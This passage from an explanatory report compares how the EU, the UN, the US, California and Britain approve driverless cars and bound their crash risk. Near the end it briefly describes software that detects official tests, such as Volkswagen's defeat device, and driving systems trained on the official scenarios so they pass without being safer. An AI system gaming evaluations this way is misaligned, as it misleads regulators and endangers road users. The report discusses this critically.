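The rule protects people only to a degree. A car three times as dangerous as human drivers would typically cover 1.4 million miles before its sixteenth injury crash, and by then would have had about one crash that caused a serious injury or death. The authority has to judge whether the information gained justifies that harm, and it can reduce the expected harm by demanding better evidence before the stage begins. It could also add separate limits, such as one for pedestrian crashes, but these would need longer stages to be equally reliable.

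These limits would be of little use without a process for counting crashes honestly, finding out why they happened and deciding whether an update has made the count out of date. The limits must also be set in advance, because a company that chooses them after seeing its results can always find one that its cars have met. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position on robots that keep learning after release. They hold that the residual risk is acceptable only if it is limited and justified, and if people can still revise their assessment of it. Setting a limit before each stage allows such revision, provided that any new limit applies only from the next stage.

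## What do regulators certify when they let a driverless car on the road?

An authority can set limits for each stage of a release only if the law gives it that power, and in some places nobody has to examine how a car drives before it goes on sale. Most countries regulate new vehicles in one of two ways, both much older than driverless cars.

The EU, Britain and Japan use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle's design before the manufacturer may sell the vehicle. The approval covers every vehicle of that type, and the manufacturer must keep building them to the approved design. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet federal standards. The regulator does not have to examine a vehicle before it goes on sale, but can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls.

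Neither system used to cover driving, because other authorities tested and licensed human drivers. An ADS is part of the vehicle but does the driver's job, so legislators have had to decide who examines its driving and how.

### European type approval

A manufacturer seeking EU approval for a fully automated vehicle must declare that its automated driving system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to occupants and other road users. The European Commission's rules also require it to submit its acceptance criteria, test results and the uncertainty of those results. The form sets no limit on how large that uncertainty may be.

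The approval authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, examines the manufacturer's safety argument. It audits the safety management system, the company's procedures for finding, assessing and controlling risk throughout the product's life. It also checks whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible and tests the car in important traffic scenarios.

Some scenarios have exact pass marks. When another vehicle cuts in front, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

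v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed and β is the car's braking deceleration, normally 6 m/s². The rules allow the car 0.1 seconds to start braking (ρ) and another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking (τ). At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the formula gives 1.64 seconds. This is a demanding test, since a human driver might need a second just to react. Under a milder requirement, if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the car has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car travelling at 50 km/h could hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h and still comply.

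A car that passes such tests can avoid these collisions, but the authority does not learn how often it will fail to. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car fails to yield to at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and the authority runs 50 tests. A car that fails once in 100 encounters has a 61 per cent chance of passing all 50, so a pass does little to confirm the claim. But if the car fails twice, the claim is almost certainly false, because a car that met it would fail two or more tests in only about one of 80,000 such series.

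An approval confirms that the safety argument meets the requirements, that the company works as its documents describe and that the car passed its tests. The conclusion that the residual risk is acceptable then follows from a legal rule rather than a calculation. Member states keep the right to regulate where and how the vehicles operate, so a type-approved robotaxi may still need local permission to carry passengers.

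### The 2026 UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two parallel regulations on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries with other systems, such as the United States.

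According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the central requirement of the draft global technical regulation is that the system be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and drive no worse than a competent and careful human driver. Guidance that experts drafted in July describes this driver as a general concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, and the guidance does not favor any one approach.

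A requirement to be as safe as a competent and careful driver leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Suppose a fleet has 120 injury crashes in 50 million miles. By Waymo's benchmark, average drivers would have had about 189 over the same distance. If competent and careful drivers crash half as often (an invented figure), they would have had about 94. The fleet would have 36 per cent fewer crashes than average drivers but 27 per cent more than careful ones. A manufacturer with a less demanding model of a careful driver could still argue that the fleet meets the requirement.

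Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft GTR, describes how a manufacturer has to support its claim:

- It runs a safety management system, with regular independent audits from inside and outside the company.
- It presents a safety case arguing that the residual risk is not unreasonable.
- It tests the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and shows that its simulations are credible.
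- After release it monitors the vehicles, investigates safety-relevant events and reports them to the authorities.
- It equips the vehicles to record safety-related data on their driving.

The draft GTR has only qualitative performance requirements, one of which is that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this would require zero risk of the ADS causing a collision, much like the German passages that Nolte and colleagues criticised. A proposal for the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, is more practical. If a collision happens during approval testing, the manufacturer has to find the root cause and, if the ADS contributed, show before approval how it has dealt with the problem.

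Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests. Under another proposal for the guidance, they may use the safety case to help choose scenarios, use simulation, and test the car at the edge of its ODD or outside it. The guidance gives little detail on how many tests are enough. For tests of a car's fallback response, the drafters removed references to statistical methods for judging sample size. They encourage manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they use but set no minimum.

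The co-chair similarly described the regulations as relying more on audits, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the industry's representative praised the result for bridging the two international agreements and their different certification systems.

Much therefore depends on monitoring. The European Commission has tested two possible warning signs on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The better one, the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88 per cent of the time. Because crashes are rare, most alarms from even this good an indicator are false. If an alarm caught 80 per cent of crashes but also went off in 20 per cent of normal stretches,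 and one stretch in 100,000 ended in a crash, there would be about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it caught. An authority would learn more from a rise in the number of alarms than from any single alarm.

### Withdrawal and entry into force

UN vehicle regulations generally allow the authority that granted an approval to withdraw it if vehicles no longer meet the requirements. A measurement can show whether a brake still meets them, but for an ADS the authority may have to decide whether a problem on the road shows an unreasonable risk. The engineering society SAE proposed guidance under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. An authority could then need a risk estimate to withdraw an approval, even though the manufacturer did not have to state one to get the approval.

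Countries that recognise an approval also depend on the authority that granted it. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence of approval authorities also covered the authorities that receive an approval. Britain's representative replied that it applied only to the granting authority, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A passenger in one country may therefore rely on an audit by inspectors in another.

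Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected start date about a month after the vote, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July started a six-month objection period. Unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. It will not bind countries that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date, nor will it bind the United States, China and Canada, which are not parties to the agreement.

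The GTR has no direct legal force in any country. Under the 1998 agreement, each party is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the GTR, or to explain in writing why it cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). China is preparing a national regulation that starts from the GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

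### Why American standards do not test driving

The United States voted for the GTR, but Sidley considers it almost certain that it will not copy the text into its own law. American standards have a different form. By law, a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and use objective terms, so that a manufacturer can check for itself whether its vehicle complies.

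Objective tests work well for brakes. A manufacturer can drive a car at 100 km/h, apply the brakes and measure the stopping distance. An objective test of driving is harder to design. If NHTSA published a fixed list of traffic scenes, developers could train their software on those scenes. If it drew scenes at random, two identical cars could get different results. For example, a car that fails once in 1,000 encounters on average has a 37 per cent chance of handling 1,000 random encounters without a failure.

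NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to turn into one or more federal standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) gives no date for these standards. The proposals NHTSA published in the following months concern equipment and would not test the software's ability to drive. For example, cars without manual controls would no longer need windscreen wipers, defrosters or a display of the selected gear, and NHTSA would adapt its brake tests to cars without a pedal. These changes make sense because such cars have no driver who needs a clear view.

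NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance, with planned chapters on safety cases, safety management and behaviour in work zones. The agency will accept comments until at least July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would go further and require manufacturers to have a safety case. It would also expand NHTSA's authority and replace the states' separate rules with a federal framework. But manufacturers would still certify their own cars unless NHTSA had to approve the safety case before a car went on sale.

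Until there is a standard for driving, NHTSA mainly acts after something has gone wrong. Companies have to report certain crashes, and between June and the end of 2025 they reported 517 involving an ADS and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up on both kinds of report had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. A recall shows that the regulator or the manufacturer found a specific defect, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence about a car's total risk, particularly since companies do not have to report how far their cars have driven.

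### The Zoox exemption

A manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet a federal standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption. In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox received one for a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals.

The law allows an exemption for commercial use on four grounds. One is economic hardship for a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply. The other three are developing a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard, developing a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety, and selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption. NHTSA must also ask for public comments before it decides and find that the exemption is in the public interest.

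Since June 2025 NHTSA has used a new way to attach conditions to exemptions for automated vehicles. The published decision permanently subjects the vehicles to continued oversight, while a separate operational authorisation sets out what they may currently do. NHTSA can change the authorisation quickly as the software improves or safety problems arise. A company might start with a few slow vehicles in one district and later get permission for a whole city.

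This is close to the staged release that the process argument favours. NHTSA describes how it can widen or narrow a company's permission, but an important gap is that its notice sets no general crash rate or amount of driving at which it must do either. The agency can therefore respond to unexpected evidence, but outsiders cannot tell in advance what evidence would make it stop a fleet.

Waymo's converted production cars still have steering wheels and pedals, so they can meet the existing standards without an exemption. If a company installed the same driving software in such a car and in one without a steering wheel, NHTSA would examine only the second before its commercial release, even though the software might be just as likely to miss a pedestrian in either.

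### California

American states decide who may operate vehicles on their roads, and some of them fill part of this gap. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Under the DMV's 2018 rules, a manufacturer applying to deploy cars had to certify that it had tested them and was satisfied that they were safe for public roads. The central safety statement therefore still came from the manufacturer, even with a state permit added to the federal system.

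The DMV's power to restrict a permit matters more for safety than that statement. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways but let the company keep operating on city streets. It did not have to calculate the fleet's total risk for either decision. A repeated dangerous behaviour was enough to justify the freeway ban, despite Waymo's low injury rate on other roads.

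A California permit shows that the company has met the permit's conditions and that the DMV has not found sufficient reason to withdraw it. This is useful as long as the DMV learns about problems quickly. If Congress replaced state rules with a federal framework, it could weaken the DMV's power to withdraw permits, depending on how much control over operation it left to the states.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

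Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate authorisation for self-driving. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching the road. In the Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

The government has to set out what is acceptable in a written statement of safety principles. Its two aims must be that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads will be safer with the vehicles than without them. The second aim matters because vehicles could meet the first and still cause more deaths overall, for example if they replaced bus trips.

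British law already defined careless driving in similar terms, as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. A court applies that standard to what one person did on one occasion, but an authority that approves an ADS has to apply it to millions of future journeys. No crash statistics exist for careful and competent drivers alone, so somebody has to decide which drivers to leave out before the standard can be turned into a number.

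The Act also requires a company to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. The government can fine that company and vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false answers about it can be a crime, so the Act covers the kind of concealment that led to Cruise's collapse.

Most of this system has not started yet. In 2025 the government announced it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027 and allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. A pilot permit is not full authorisation, so it should not count as proof that a vehicle meets the careful and competent standard.

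### The systems compared

| System | What the approval or declaration covers | Who makes it | Evidence | How long it lasts | Numerical bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU type approval | The safety argument, company procedures and tests meet the rules | Approval authority | Documents, audit, spot checks and tests | While vehicles conform to the approved type | None; 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is only indicative |
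| UN Regulation No. 185 (from 2027 at the earliest) | The ADS poses no unreasonable risk and matches a competent and careful driver | Approval authority | Safety case, audit, tests and monitoring | While vehicles conform to the approved type | None |
| US federal standards | The vehicle meets standards for equipment and crash protection | Manufacturer | The manufacturer's own tests | Applies when the vehicle is sold; recalls may follow | None |
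| US commercial exemption | A departure from those standards has a legal ground and serves the public interest | NHTSA | Application and public comments | For a limited period, with operating terms that NHTSA can change | None |
| California deployment permit | The company may operate under stated conditions | DMV, after the manufacturer certifies safety | Application and the manufacturer's tests | Until the DMV restricts or withdraws it | None |
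| British authorisation (planned) | The vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Transport secretary | Regulations will set the details | Until the government suspends or withdraws it | None; a comparison with careful and competent drivers |

The GTR is missing from the table because it creates no approval of its own.

### Can an unsafe car pass an audit?

An audit mostly checks whether a company has sound procedures and follows them. Suppose a developer has to review its training data for every kind of vehicle that children use. Three engineers carry out the review and sign it, but none of them knows that one district has just bought buses with a new type of stop signal. Everyone has followed the procedure and the auditor finds the signed review, but the cars drive past the new buses when their stop signals are on.

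The new rules are part of the problem. In a paper submitted in September 2026, Britain pointed out that some requirements in the UN regulation have no instructions for assessing them, and that some assessment instructions match no requirement. An assessor could therefore follow every instruction and still leave a requirement unchecked. The drafting group is preparing a second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029.

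End-to-end systems are harder to assess. Japan has warned the drafting group that these systems' decisions are hard to interpret, reproduce or trace after an accident, and has proposed examining whether they need separate requirements. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage AI, including their data, training and changes to models, so that approval authorities would not have to re-examine a model after every update. This would suit companies that release software every few weeks, but passengers would depend even more on the audit. Zhao and colleagues' calculations show that even a small doubt about whether an update made the car less safe can cancel much of the assurance from earlier driving.

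The European Commission does not rely on audits alone. It also requires documents, on the grounds that performance tests cannot fully cover such complex systems. Results from fixed tests can also mislead. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. A developer could get good results without cheating by training driving software heavily on the official scenarios, without making it much safer elsewhere.

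After that scandal, the EU gave the Commission the power to test vehicles already on the market and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. This makes manufacturers less likely to seek out the most lenient national authority. These powers deter emissions violations more than unsafe driving, because an inspector can measure a car's exhaust in a day but would need records from a large fleet to show that its cars injure people too often.

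Regulators also say that approval is only the start, since manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles and remain responsible for them. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, agrees that approval is only a first step. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, welcomes the UN rules but denies that they are "the definitive validation of this technology". He expects operational experience to be the true test.

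That fairly describes what the rules can do, but it means the public takes part in the test. Within weeks, monitoring can expose a car that often causes minor injuries. It will not reveal a slightly raised death rate for years, and in the meantime the approval stays valid unless another fault comes to light. Regulators could make the cars' safety easier to judge without inventing a universal limit. The EU form already has entries for the manufacturer's acceptance criteria and the uncertainty of its results. If authorities published those entries along with each fleet's mileage and crashes, outsiders could check whether the cars were as safe as their makers had claimed.
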